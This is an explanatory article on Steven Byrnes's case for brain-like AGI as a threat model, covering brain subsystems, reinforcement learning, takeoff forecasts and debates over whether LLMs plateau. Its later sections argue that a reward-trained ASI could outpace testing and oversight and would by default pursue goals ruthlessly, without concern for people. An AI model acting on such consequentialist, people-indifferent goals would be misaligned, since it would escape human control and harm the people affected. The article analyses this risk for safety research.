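# Brain-like AGI as a risk to plan for and as a route to safe AI, and what alignment can borrow from human kindness

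## What brain-like AGI is, and two ways it enters alignment research

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and choose by the same broad methods as the human brain. AGI here means AI that can figure out and do new things across domains, as capable humans can. The idea comes up mainly in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems try to do what people want. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has written the most about it, chiefly in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts first published in 2022 and heavily revised in 2026. Much of the vocabulary below comes from him.

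Authors define AGI differently, and Byrnes's standard is high. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he gives the example of an AI founding a company and growing it over years, without human intervention, to a billion dollars of annual revenue. He judges that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind today's chatbots) fall far short of that. LLMs get most of their ability from imitation learning, training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, in their case human text. Byrnes says he neither knows nor cares exactly where AGI begins. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far more capable than any human.

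Alignment researchers are interested in brain-like AGI for two reasons. Some treat it as a threat model, a specific scenario of how harm could happen, and use it to decide what to prepare for. Others hope that AI would be safer if it resembled the brain, since human brains are the only kind of general intelligence we know can be compassionate and honest, at least some of the time. Both groups need an account of how people come to want what they want. Byrnes's account uses concepts from reinforcement learning.

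### Reinforcement learning, briefly

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns to choose actions that lead to higher reward. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule that computes it from what happens to the agent or inside it. In AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, the reward is plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. This rule contains no strategy. AlphaZero learns its strategy through training, and the same learning algorithm with a different reward function would have become good at something else, such as losing games.

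A reward that arrives at move sixty is not much help at move five. Many RL systems therefore also learn an estimate of how much reward to expect from a given situation. RL researchers call the part that makes this estimate the critic, and the part that proposes what to do the actor. One standard way to train the critic compares each estimate with the next one. Let V(s) be the estimated value of the present situation, r the reward that arrives on leaving it, and V(s′) the estimated value of the situation that follows. The error is then

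δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number a little below one, makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than the critic estimated, so the algorithm raises V(s) and makes the actor's last choice more likely in future. If the agent also has a learned world model, with which it can predict the consequences of a plan before acting on it, the whole arrangement is model-based actor-critic RL.

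Neuroscientists have found something much like δ in the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, describes how some neurons that release dopamine respond in close parallel to such errors. This doesn't explain where the reward comes from, since there is no one inside the brain to assign it.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), the third post of his series, Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns its content from scratch. A part that does so produces noise early in life and becomes useful only through experience, like an artificial neural network that starts from random numbers. Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume learns this way, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls all this the learning subsystem. The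 genome still fixes its learning rules and general layout but, in his view, doesn't supply its content, so a newborn's cortex holds no idea of a friend or a loaf of bread.

The remainder is the steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the base of the brain. Here evolution did write in content, as a large collection of specific rules. When cold, get goosebumps. When undernourished, produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, cut back on growth and fertility, and dull pain. Some of these rules act on the body directly. Others send training signals to the learning subsystem, above all reward, and the components of that reward are what Byrnes means by innate drives. They are also his explanation of why a human and a squirrel end up doing such different things with broadly similar learning algorithms: one brainstem rewards social status,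 the other rewards burying nuts in autumn. (He flags the example as oversimplified.)

The steering subsystem has to detect what is going on in order to give reward, and it cannot simply read this from the cortex. For example, a mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, which usually means a bird. Some neurons in the mouse's visual cortex may come to represent that pattern, but which ones depends on the animal's experience, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons to connect to an escape reflex. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own senses. The anatomy fits this conclusion, since mammals have both a visual cortex and a superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that processes vision separately. Byrnes would deliberately build this duplication into an AGI, though other writers have called it clumsy design.

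Crude inborn senses cannot explain every reaction, though, because people respond strongly to things that no inborn detector could pick out. Asterisk's essay describes the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. Evolution could not have written the categories "scientist" or "admired" into the brainstem. Byrnes therefore proposes a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one particular steering signal, such as "I am about to taste something sweet" or "this will end in tears", from whatever is active in the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem then receives a short list of predictions that its inborn rules can use without access to the concepts behind them.

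Byrnes's two subsystems are both ancient; even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body, alongside inborn circuitry. His division resembles Paul MacLean's older, discredited "triune brain" theory, which stacked a rational human layer on top of a mammalian one and a reptilian one, but he rejects that theory outright. On his account, a hunger striker's wish for food and her wish for justice both trace back to innate drives in the steering subsystem, however much learning came in between, so the division is not between reason and appetite.

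The parts of an RL agent map fairly directly onto the brain. The world model and the actor are both mainly in the cortex, and Byrnes groups them as one "Thought Generator" because in a brain, a plan and a prediction of its results are parts of the same thought. The critic is in the striatum, and the reward function is in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes does not claim that brains run any algorithm from today's textbooks. In particular, textbook rewards depend on the state of the world and the agent's actions, while rewards in the brain also depend on what the animal is thinking. This difference will be important later.

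### A hungry person smells bread

A woman who skipped lunch is walking home and catches the smell of a bakery. Here is what happens next if Byrnes is right.

The smell reaches the learning subsystem through the piriform cortex and the amygdala. It also seems to reach the steering subsystem directly, by an obscure pathway through structures called the necklace glomeruli. The hypothalamus has already registered that she is low on energy.

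Her world model predicts from the smell that there is a bakery round the corner and that it is probably still open. She thinks, "I'll turn left and buy a roll". This thought is a plan that includes its expected results, and the Thought Assessors evaluate it immediately. One predicts food in the mouth within minutes. Another, the critic proper, estimates how good the plan is overall. Suppose this estimate is low, because she usually passes the shop after a large lunch.

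The steering subsystem can accept the critic's estimate or override it. Here it receives a prediction of food and a signal of low energy, and its inborn rules rate that combination highly, regardless of what the critic learned on afternoons when she was full. The thought therefore persists and begins to control her muscles, and she turns left.

Or she might first remember that dinner is at seven and her husband is cooking. Her brain evaluates this thought in the same way. If it rates worse than the thought of the roll, it fades and the thought of the roll returns. If it rates better, she walks on. Byrnes holds that the brain has to compare such thoughts largely one after the other, because each is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and two at once would interfere. On this account, her reluctance to disappoint her husband also comes from innate social drives, two of which Byrnes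 calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

If she buys the roll, the taste reaches the gustatory cortex and a taste centre in the brainstem, reward follows, and the critic's estimate for the plan goes up. Her world model also takes in the new opening hours on the door. Next week she may set out for the bakery before she smells anything. By then she has an explicit goal, "I want to go to that bakery", that was not in her genome.

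Laboratory work supports some links in this chain. The obvious candidate for the hunger signal is AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that become active when the body is short of energy. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that these neurons regulate how much dopamine food releases, and that stimulating them strengthens the response to food but not to a non-food object or a drug. They do this by reducing the inhibition of dopamine neurons, and they do not raise the background level of dopamine when no food is present. This is close to what we should see in the brain if hunger makes it "start rewarding the cortex for getting food". There is less evidence about the role of smell. *Acute Fasting Modulates Food-Seeking Behavior and Neural Signaling in the Piriform Cortex* cites earlier work in which neuropeptide Y, a hypothalamic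 signalling molecule, mediated hungry animals' attraction to food odours, but notes that nobody had yet established whether the signal alters how smells are processed.

The real circuitry is also more complicated than hunger neurons firing until the stomach is full. AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds of an animal detecting food, often before it has eaten anything. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to switch these neurons on in mice for a short period before food was available. The mice then sought food and ate intensely after the stimulation had stopped, so whatever drives the eating outlasts the firing of the cells that set it off. None of these experiments tests the more ambitious parts of the account, such as the Thought Assessors or the override of the critic.

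### What "brain-like" does not require

Byrnes defines brain-like AGI by its algorithms, whether developers reverse-engineer them from the brain or reinvent them without studying neuroscience.

Brain-like AGI does not need special hardware. Real neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and some engineers build chips that imitate this, but an algorithm that runs on spiking neurons can in principle run on ordinary chips too.

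A biological body is optional too. Some neuroscientists argue that intelligence depends on acting in the world through a body, and Byrnes takes a position somewhere in the middle of that debate. He points to the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who won acclaim despite lifelong quadriplegia. If some aspect of embodiment turns out to matter, he says, programmers can supply a virtual body, a robot, or simulated hormones. This answers the objection that an AGI could not have a body, but it leaves open how much a very different body would change what the AGI learns to care about.

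Brain-like AGI also differs from whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a particular person's brain in software, including their memories and character. A brain-like AGI would start out ignorant and learn, and what it became would depend on its reward function and experience.

The definition of brain-like AGI leaves out human motives, which is the omission that surprises people most. Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into what general intelligence needs, what else humans happen to have, and what else a programmer might think of. Curiosity probably belongs in the first group, at least early in training, but the drives behind love, guilt and the sense of fairness do not. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social drives but can still understand the world and make plans perfectly well. This evidence is informal, and it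 concerns people who still have most human drives, but it is enough for the narrow point that general intelligence does not need the full set. One of his examples of what a programmer might add is a drive to increase a company's bank balance. An AGI with a cortex-like learner and that reward function would count as brain-like in the sense that Byrnes and this discussion use.

### How far neuroscientists agree

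It is hard to dispute that the brain, in a loose sense, combines a world model with reinforcement learning. People predict the consequences of their actions, and a child who touches a hot stove becomes less inclined to touch it again. The bolder claim is that the cortex and its neighbouring regions start with no content.

In a roundup he calls caricatured, Byrnes lists among his likely allies the older "connectionist" school of computational neuroscience, including Randall O'Reilly, along with Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who try to build AI on principles of the cortex. He places cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum on the other side, along with most evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Others think evolution has "pretrained" the cortex, so that it does useful things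 from the start. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to rebuild human kindness, because if people are born with machinery for recognising friends and rivals, a designer would have to copy that machinery as well as get the reward function right.

Recent counts of cell types support this view. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews new atlases of the mouse brain and finds the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep structures. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but only a small number of types, repeated many times. We would expect this pattern if evolution had built many specific rules into the deep structures and enlarged a general-purpose learner in the cortex and cerebellum.

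I would not lean on it too hard.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It credits Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing, so it did not arrive at the idea independently. Even a cortex with few cell types could have inborn content in how those cells connect. Asterisk's essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

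### Three claims that people run together

Anyone who works on the safety of brain-like AGI soon meets the assumption that they must be in favour of it. The confusion comes from treating these as one position:

- Someone may build brain-like AGI, so researchers should plan for it.
- Developers should make AI brain-like, because that would be safer.
- Some mechanisms behind human kindness are worth borrowing, whatever kind of AI people build.

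People can plan for brain-like AGI without wanting it, as long as they think it is likely enough to worry about. Byrnes compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety.

The claim that developers should aim for likeness to the brain is much stronger, because it implies that brain-like AI is better than the alternatives. Anyone who makes it also has to specify which likeness matters, since the AGI that cares only about a bank balance has a brain-like learner and is no kinder as a result.

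A more modest approach is to borrow from the brain, by studying how social drives produce concern for others and adapting only what looks useful. Asterisk's essay cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has taken some hope from maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a far more capable mother. The essay suggests that Byrnes's framework could turn this idea into a research programme, but warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to ASI.

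Byrnes supports planning for brain-like AGI and borrowing from human kindness, but he opposes building brain-like AGI as a safety measure, since he expects it to go catastrophically wrong by default. He studies human social drives in the hope of adapting some of them. He opposes copying them all because an AGI would probably not grow up in a human body among humans, and some human traits, such as teenage angst, would be undesirable in an AGI. Planning for brain-like AGI and studying human drives are consistent with opposing its construction, as neither requires building it.

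His version of borrowing depends on his forecast more than the bare claim suggests, because he wants to borrow reward functions, which are most useful in a system that learns its goals from reward throughout its life. Asterisk's essay concedes that if LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI, his model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. Chen and Macosko are more hopeful. They suggest that today's models may be hard to align partly because developers add a thin layer of human preferences after the main training, whereas evolution supplied many opposing drives. This is speculation at the end of a paper about cell types, but if it is right, the borrowing could start with existing systems.

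## The argument for preparing for brain-like AGI

Byrnes wants people to prepare for brain-like AGI because he expects AGI to arrive that way. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a yearly review of his own work, he says that human intelligence comes from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from LLMs and more powerful. He says that nobody knows how this algorithm works today, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, and then AGI and ASI will follow.

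He expects such systems to be easy to use and profitable while they are weak enough to control. After that, people would have to rely on the systems having good motives, which he doesn't expect unless researchers invent new techniques first.

### The four premises

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex starts out without content, but Byrnes has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on the answer. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), his fullest statement of the forecast, he describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. For readers who doubt that these units explain intelligence, he argues from the whole brain instead. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet that one design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Byrnes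 concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to find.

This is good evidence that a compact recipe for intelligence exists. We can infer much less from it about how hard the recipe is to find, since evolution had a very long time to search. It also reflects what societies can do as much as what brains can do. Inventing the rocket took a great many people over thousands of years, each starting from what others had worked out.

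The second premise claims both that brains differ from LLMs and that the brain's algorithm is more powerful. The first claim is easier to support. Artificial neural networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. The science historian Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), calls their framework "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems connect. But this difference doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is more powerful. For that, Byrnes points to things that people do and LLMs, in his view, don't. People build companies without a higher intelligence assigning them tasks. Children who grow up with no grammatical language create one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas an LLM trained without any grammatical text would never start producing grammar. The language example shows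 that people and LLMs learn differently, but it matters less for what LLMs can eventually do, because their developers have plenty of grammatical text.

The third premise, that nobody understands the algorithm, is the most secure. Byrnes counts dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, its supporters could turn it into a program that sees, talks and does science, but so far they have produced only toy models. This ignorance also limits any claim about the algorithm, including Byrnes's estimate of how much computing power it needs.

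The premise that someone will work it out is harder to judge, because people have been trying for decades. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with whom Byrnes often disagrees, has argued that hugely profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long, so if a far better kind of AI were within reach, somebody would probably have found it. Byrnes concedes that history mostly supports Christiano. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize but might still have a short proof. He suggests that AGI will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", but adds that nobody really knows.

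### A hedge and a bet

Byrnes gives two reasons for working on this scenario instead of LLMs, which he calls his diplomatic and undiplomatic answers.

Byrnes's diplomatic argument is that safety researchers should divide their work among the kinds of algorithm AGI might use, because AGI by his definition doesn't exist yet and nobody knows which kind it will be. At present they don't. Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to ASI.

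The undiplomatic argument is a bet that LLMs will plateau. On this view, they will keep improving as tools but never become the equivalent of a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. Someone who rejects this bet can still accept preparing for brain-like AGI as a hedge, because even an unlikely scenario can deserve more attention than it gets.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 75 percent chance the first AGI will be based on LLMs and a 25 percent chance it will be brain-like. A thousand researchers are preparing for the first case and ten for the second. In either case, each doubling of the number of researchers preparing for that case adds two percentage points to the chance of a good outcome.

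An eleventh researcher on brain-like AGI then adds 2 × log₂(11/10), or about 0.28 points, if AGI turns out to be brain-like. Multiplying by the 25 percent chance of that gives 0.069 points. One more researcher on LLMs adds 2 × log₂(1001/1000), or about 0.0029 points, and multiplying by the 75 percent chance of the LLM scenario gives 0.0022. The newcomer therefore does roughly thirty times as much expected good by working on the less likely scenario. The two choices would be equally good only if the chance of brain-like AGI fell to about 1 percent.

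The advantage of switching to brain-like AGI shrinks as more researchers switch, so this is not a reason for everyone to do so. On these assumptions, it is best for a quarter of researchers to work on brain-like AGI, matching its probability.

The weakest assumption is that a researcher makes equal progress on both problems. Researchers can run experiments on LLMs but not on brain-like AGI. Byrnes compares his 2025 attempt to solve its alignment to wading through waist-deep mud. If work on brain-like AGI were thirty times less productive, the advantage would disappear.

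The plan also depends on developers noticing the danger, looking for a solution, and being willing to use what they find. Byrnes imagines future researchers who are building brain-like AI and have to fill in its reward function. Early on, they try obvious ones, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again. At some level of capability, this trial and error stops being safe. If the researchers notice in time, they may search the literature for a reward function that works, and Byrnes wants them to find something useful there.

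### Who is trying to build it

The company Flourish has the most explicit plan to learn from the brain. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded it in 2025. It raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which cites Wired. About a fifth came from Bezos, and the other investors include Alphabet's venture arm, GV.

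Flourish's stated goal is efficiency. The company says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information, and it wants to cut that by more than a factor of ten. To learn how, it plans an in-house neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, which are among the best-known candidates for the repeating unit of the cortex. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and in the nearer term it wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. None of this is a plan for AGI, but if Byrnes is right about the cortex, a company that finds out how cortical columns learn will have found the main ingredient of AGI.

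Byrnes is a research fellow at the Astera Institute, which has supported his work since August 2022. Astera also has a programme on brain-inspired AI, so it funds both attempts to build brain-like AI and attempts to make it safe.

Jeff Hawkins has spent many years trying to turn a theory of the cortex into working AI. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, uses the brain more as inspiration. He doubts that LLMs can reach human-level intelligence. His proposed alternative has a learned world model, an actor, a critic and a set of built-in drives, and it looks a lot like the scheme Byrnes finds in the brain. SiliconANGLE lists JEPA, an architecture that came out of this line of work, among the alternatives to LLMs, and Meta has adapted it for robots.

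In *The Era of Experience*, Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, argue that AI should learn mostly from its own experience instead of from human data. Their approach doesn't rely on neuroscience, but Byrnes thinks this sort of research could still lead to brain-like AGI if researchers reinvent the brain's methods. In a 2025 reply, he argued that their approach has an unsolved alignment problem.

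The sums involved are still small next to what LLM developers spend. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes repeats an estimate that each LLM company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, broadly defined. Flourish's entire funding round is at most a twentieth of what one such company spends on data in a year. But Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would need very little money, so this gap may not be reassuring.

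### Little computing power and little warning

He thinks a single consumer gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. With the work spread across more chips, training would take perhaps a couple of weeks. By his estimate, training would use a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022.

*Foom & Doom 1* gives only part of the case for this figure, which rests mainly on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes and how. It does point out that different learning algorithms perform differently with the same compute, as researchers showed in 2020 by comparing transformers, the networks behind LLMs, with an older design. So we can't use the enormous cost of training LLMs to work out what another algorithm would cost, or even whether it would be cheap.

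Byrnes also expects very little further research between the first impressive brain-like system and ASI, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

The difference comes from how each kind of system gets started. An LLM picks up human knowledge by imitation, so it becomes useful while it still lacks many abilities. A brain-like learner has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far past it, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to follow the same pattern. He thinks that by the time such a system can do intellectual work that LLMs can't, its developers will have solved nearly all the hard problems, and they can then add more artificial neurons, run it faster or make copies.

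He also thinks a general learner would make much of today's development work unnecessary. A person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without a research programme, and he expects one AGI design to learn jobs across industries in the same way.

Put together, these claims give a takeoff, the period between seeming irrelevance and ASI, of somewhere between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run might cross the whole distance. Many people who expect a fast takeoff rely on AI improving itself, and Byrnes doesn't have to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rough formula for the process:

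rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think recalcitrance is high but automated AI researchers will supply overwhelming effort. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so an ordinary amount of effort is enough for a fast takeoff.

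Christiano's side of the debate has a good objection to this. Developers can speed up, scale up and copy an AI before it reaches human level. They could use these advantages to make a mediocre brain-like system useful years before a really good one exists, which would give the world warning. Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff requires a bottleneck, some missing ingredient without which a system can do impressive things but can't reach ASI despite hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He adds that developers who got stuck on a detail could look it up in the 100,000 or so existing papers on how the brain works.

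Nobody knows how the algorithm works, which weakens his reply. Being unable to think of a bottleneck is not much evidence that there isn't one. The comparison with AlphaZero is also too favorable to his argument. As a commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post about imitative learning pointed out, Go has properties that many other domains lack. A computer can play a game to the end in moments and determine the winner with certainty, but nobody can do that with a new company.

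But if Byrnes is even roughly right, a lot of current safety planning fails. Tens of thousands of people and groups would be able to train an ASI, so governments would gain little from knowing where the giant data centres are. Developers might never release the system before it became superintelligent, because engineers could be improving it instead of preparing it for customers. Test results would be misleading, since a system that keeps learning can fail a task today and work out how to do it next week. Byrnes also expects that asking early brain-like systems to help with alignment would fail, because any system good enough to help would find it easier to invent ASI. A single group that was far ahead and kept its methods secret could slow down on purpose, but he thinks that would gain months at best.

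This is why he wants people to start now, while the technology looks irrelevant. Researchers could wait to study a primitive brain-like AGI if takeoff were slow, but in a fast takeoff the developers might have only what researchers had already published to work with.

### Whether language models will plateau

"Granted, LLMs haven't plateaued yet," Byrnes wrote in December 2025. "But any day now, right?" LLMs kept improving through most of 2026. They completed longer tasks on their own and took on more of the work of AI research, under human supervision. They also did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions.

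Success at longer tasks is the weakest evidence against Byrnes, because an AI can finish a long job by combining familiar steps. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to testing what he doubts LLMs can do, since a player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But learning a game is much easier than building up a field of knowledge over years, which is where he thinks LLMs fail. His forecast could also be undermined if LLMs discover the next paradigm themselves. He expects them only to be helpful tools in that search, but says he wouldn't much care if he were wrong, since his work concerns the world after the discovery.

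Some of the most striking results have come from mathematics, where by July 2026 LLMs had found new proofs, including one concerning the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could follow that proof quickly using concepts they already had. He compares it to hearing a stranger's name, which is new information but not a new way of thinking. His standard for real novelty is the growth of number theory over 200 years into the Langlands programme, a vast body of ideas that takes a beginner years to understand. He defends this high standard by pointing out that AlphaZero outdid centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

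#### Copying a learner

These replies rest on a theory of what LLMs lack. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that a chatbot normally remembers nothing of an earlier conversation. Two popular fixes are a longer context window, which is the text an LLM can take into account at once, and a searchable set of notes. Byrnes thinks both address the wrong problem, because no notes could replace the twenty years it takes a 15-year-old to become a world expert at 35.

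*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that an LLM cannot pick up this ability by copying people who have it. In the simplest example, an RL agent learns the Atari game Breakout. The agent keeps changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, over a million rounds of training. A transformer watches the agent and learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights, as they usually do before releasing an LLM.

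The transformer may be able to imitate how the agent plays at a given stage. To imitate how the agent improves, the transformer would have to reproduce, with its own weights fixed, the changes that a completely different algorithm makes to the agent's weights over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out how the agent ends up playing is to run the agent's learning algorithm, which would no longer be imitation learning.

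In his second thought experiment, an LLM trained without any linear algebra is given a stack of textbooks on the subject in its context window and asked to extend it. He predicts that it would fail completely. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and he thinks there are too few layers to get through all the prerequisites in a single pass. The LLM then starts on the next token with the same textbooks and no more understanding than before. A human student would also find the first page baffling, but she would understand it after some weeks because her brain would have changed.

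A commenter on the post objected that an LLM can write out its reasoning. Once it has grasped what a matrix is, it can write an explanation for later passes to build on, and RL could train it to write explanations that suit it well. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the LLM again has to understand in a single pass. The commenter still found it plausible that a good enough text would exist for some near-future LLM, though nobody has tested this.

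More important in practice, the same commenter also argued that automating AI research might not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the concepts are already in the training data and there is plenty left to do with them.

Byrnes's argument is also limited to LLMs whose weights stay fixed, and developers can change the weights. Another commenter pointed to a method published by the company Sakana AI in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning. But he says his post doesn't address whether some loop of gathering data and retraining could work, and he warns readers not to conclude from the post that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

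#### What reinforcement learning adds

LLM developers now supplement imitation with RL from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for instance by running code the model wrote. If this kind of training were building large new bodies of knowledge, as it did for AlphaZero, the limits of imitation would hardly matter.

In his July 2026 post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argues that LLMs still get most of their ability from imitation. Imitation teaches the model something with every token, while RL may provide only one piece of feedback at the end of a long attempt. He estimates that even if RL used half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. He also cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that when a model with RL could solve a problem, the same model without it could usually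 solve it too, given a thousand tries.

He measures each stage in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the chance of success. In an example he says is made up, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1 percent, which he counts as 322 bits. RL then raises it from 0.1 to 90 percent, which is only log₂(900), or about 10 bits.

Byrnes doesn't rely heavily on the experiments, since they used older, open models instead of the best current ones. A paper by Liu and colleagues also reports the opposite, that RL lets models solve problems they never solve without it, however often they try. Byrnes has an alternative explanation for this result. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never.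 If RL raises the figure to 95 percent per step, the model will succeed about 36 percent of the time without having learned any new steps.

This is a reasonable account of where the abilities come from, but it rather weakens the case for a plateau. Going from 10 to 95 percent is worth only about three bits per step, yet it made a hopeless task feasible. Another commenter added that most of the information in an LLM is facts, such as which bakery sells which pastry, while a general habit of reasoning might take very little information and matter far more. Byrnes said he basically agreed. The post itself stresses that RL makes a big practical difference, and calls it an open question whether RL could take LLMs far beyond human concepts.

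The rest of the bet is a conviction that Byrnes states openly without defending. He believes that humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever", and he admits that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview that lists Byrnes's estimate of the chance of AI doom as 90 percent, Shapira describes him as expecting LLMs to plateau before they become truly dangerous. In 2026 Byrnes was more guarded. He was confident that LLMs would never invent centuries' worth of new technology and colonise the galaxy. He leaned, with less confidence, towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity either, even if they didn't need to survive themselves, and he supported much more work on that risk.

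This position makes few claims that anyone can check in time. An LLM could transform most professions and Byrnes would still consider it only a remarkable tool. His example of an AI that founds a billion-dollar company alone is at least clear, but if he is wrong, people would find out very late.

### Herd's bet on augmented language models

Seth Herd, who works with Byrnes, also starts from neuroscience but reaches the opposite conclusion. He spent 23 years in Randall O'Reilly's laboratory building computer models of attention, memory and decision-making. He thinks there is a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first AI capable of taking over the world will be an LLM with some extra, human-like abilities.

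Herd thinks LLMs already do roughly what the language areas of the human cortex do. To work independently for long periods, they mainly need lasting memory, a better ability to detect when they are uncertain or mistaken, and executive function, the ability to keep to a plan and manage one's own thoughts. Developers have strong commercial reasons to add all of these and have started to, with coding tools that keep notes and to-do lists. Herd calls the resulting system loosely brain-like, but it would not be brain-like AGI in the sense used here, because its core would still be an LLM trained mostly by imitation.

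His forecasting record is mixed, as he acknowledges. In 2023 he expected developers to get useful agents quickly by adding memory and planning software to LLMs, but he was largely wrong about the speed and the order. He was right that step-by-step reasoning would become a major focus.

Herd and Byrnes disagree most sharply about memory. Byrnes argues that notes aren't enough. A man from 30,000 BC with a database of everything known about lasers couldn't design a cheaper laser scanner, because he couldn't understand a single entry. But Herd proposes that an LLM also be retrained periodically on the best of its notes, which would change its weights. This is roughly how the human brain works. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later replays the important ones, so that they gradually become part of general knowledge. The open problems are how to turn messy experience into useful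 training examples and how to avoid damaging what the model already knows. These are hard engineering problems, but Byrnes's argument about frozen weights doesn't show that they are insoluble.

Herd also allows that a brain in a box could overtake LLMs. The top of his range leaves 10 percent for all other routes combined. If all of that went to brain-like AGI, the invented staffing numbers from earlier would still imply that the next researcher does about ten times as much good there as on LLMs.

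## Why reward-trained agents may be ruthless, and why language models often are not

Preparing for brain-like AGI is urgent only if such a system would be dangerous. Byrnes thinks it would be, because he expects that by default it would be ruthless, pursuing its goals with no concern for people or norms except as means. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) presents his argument as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who objects that practically every mind anyone has met, human or LLM, is nothing like this.

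Byrnes argues that an AI that builds up a company over several years cannot be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. He sees only two possible explanations. Either the AI imitates people who already know what to do, or it has consequentialist desires, meaning desires about how the future turns out, and searches for actions that will fulfil them. RL and planning algorithms work in the second way, and such a search favours decent methods only if decency is one of the things the agent wants.

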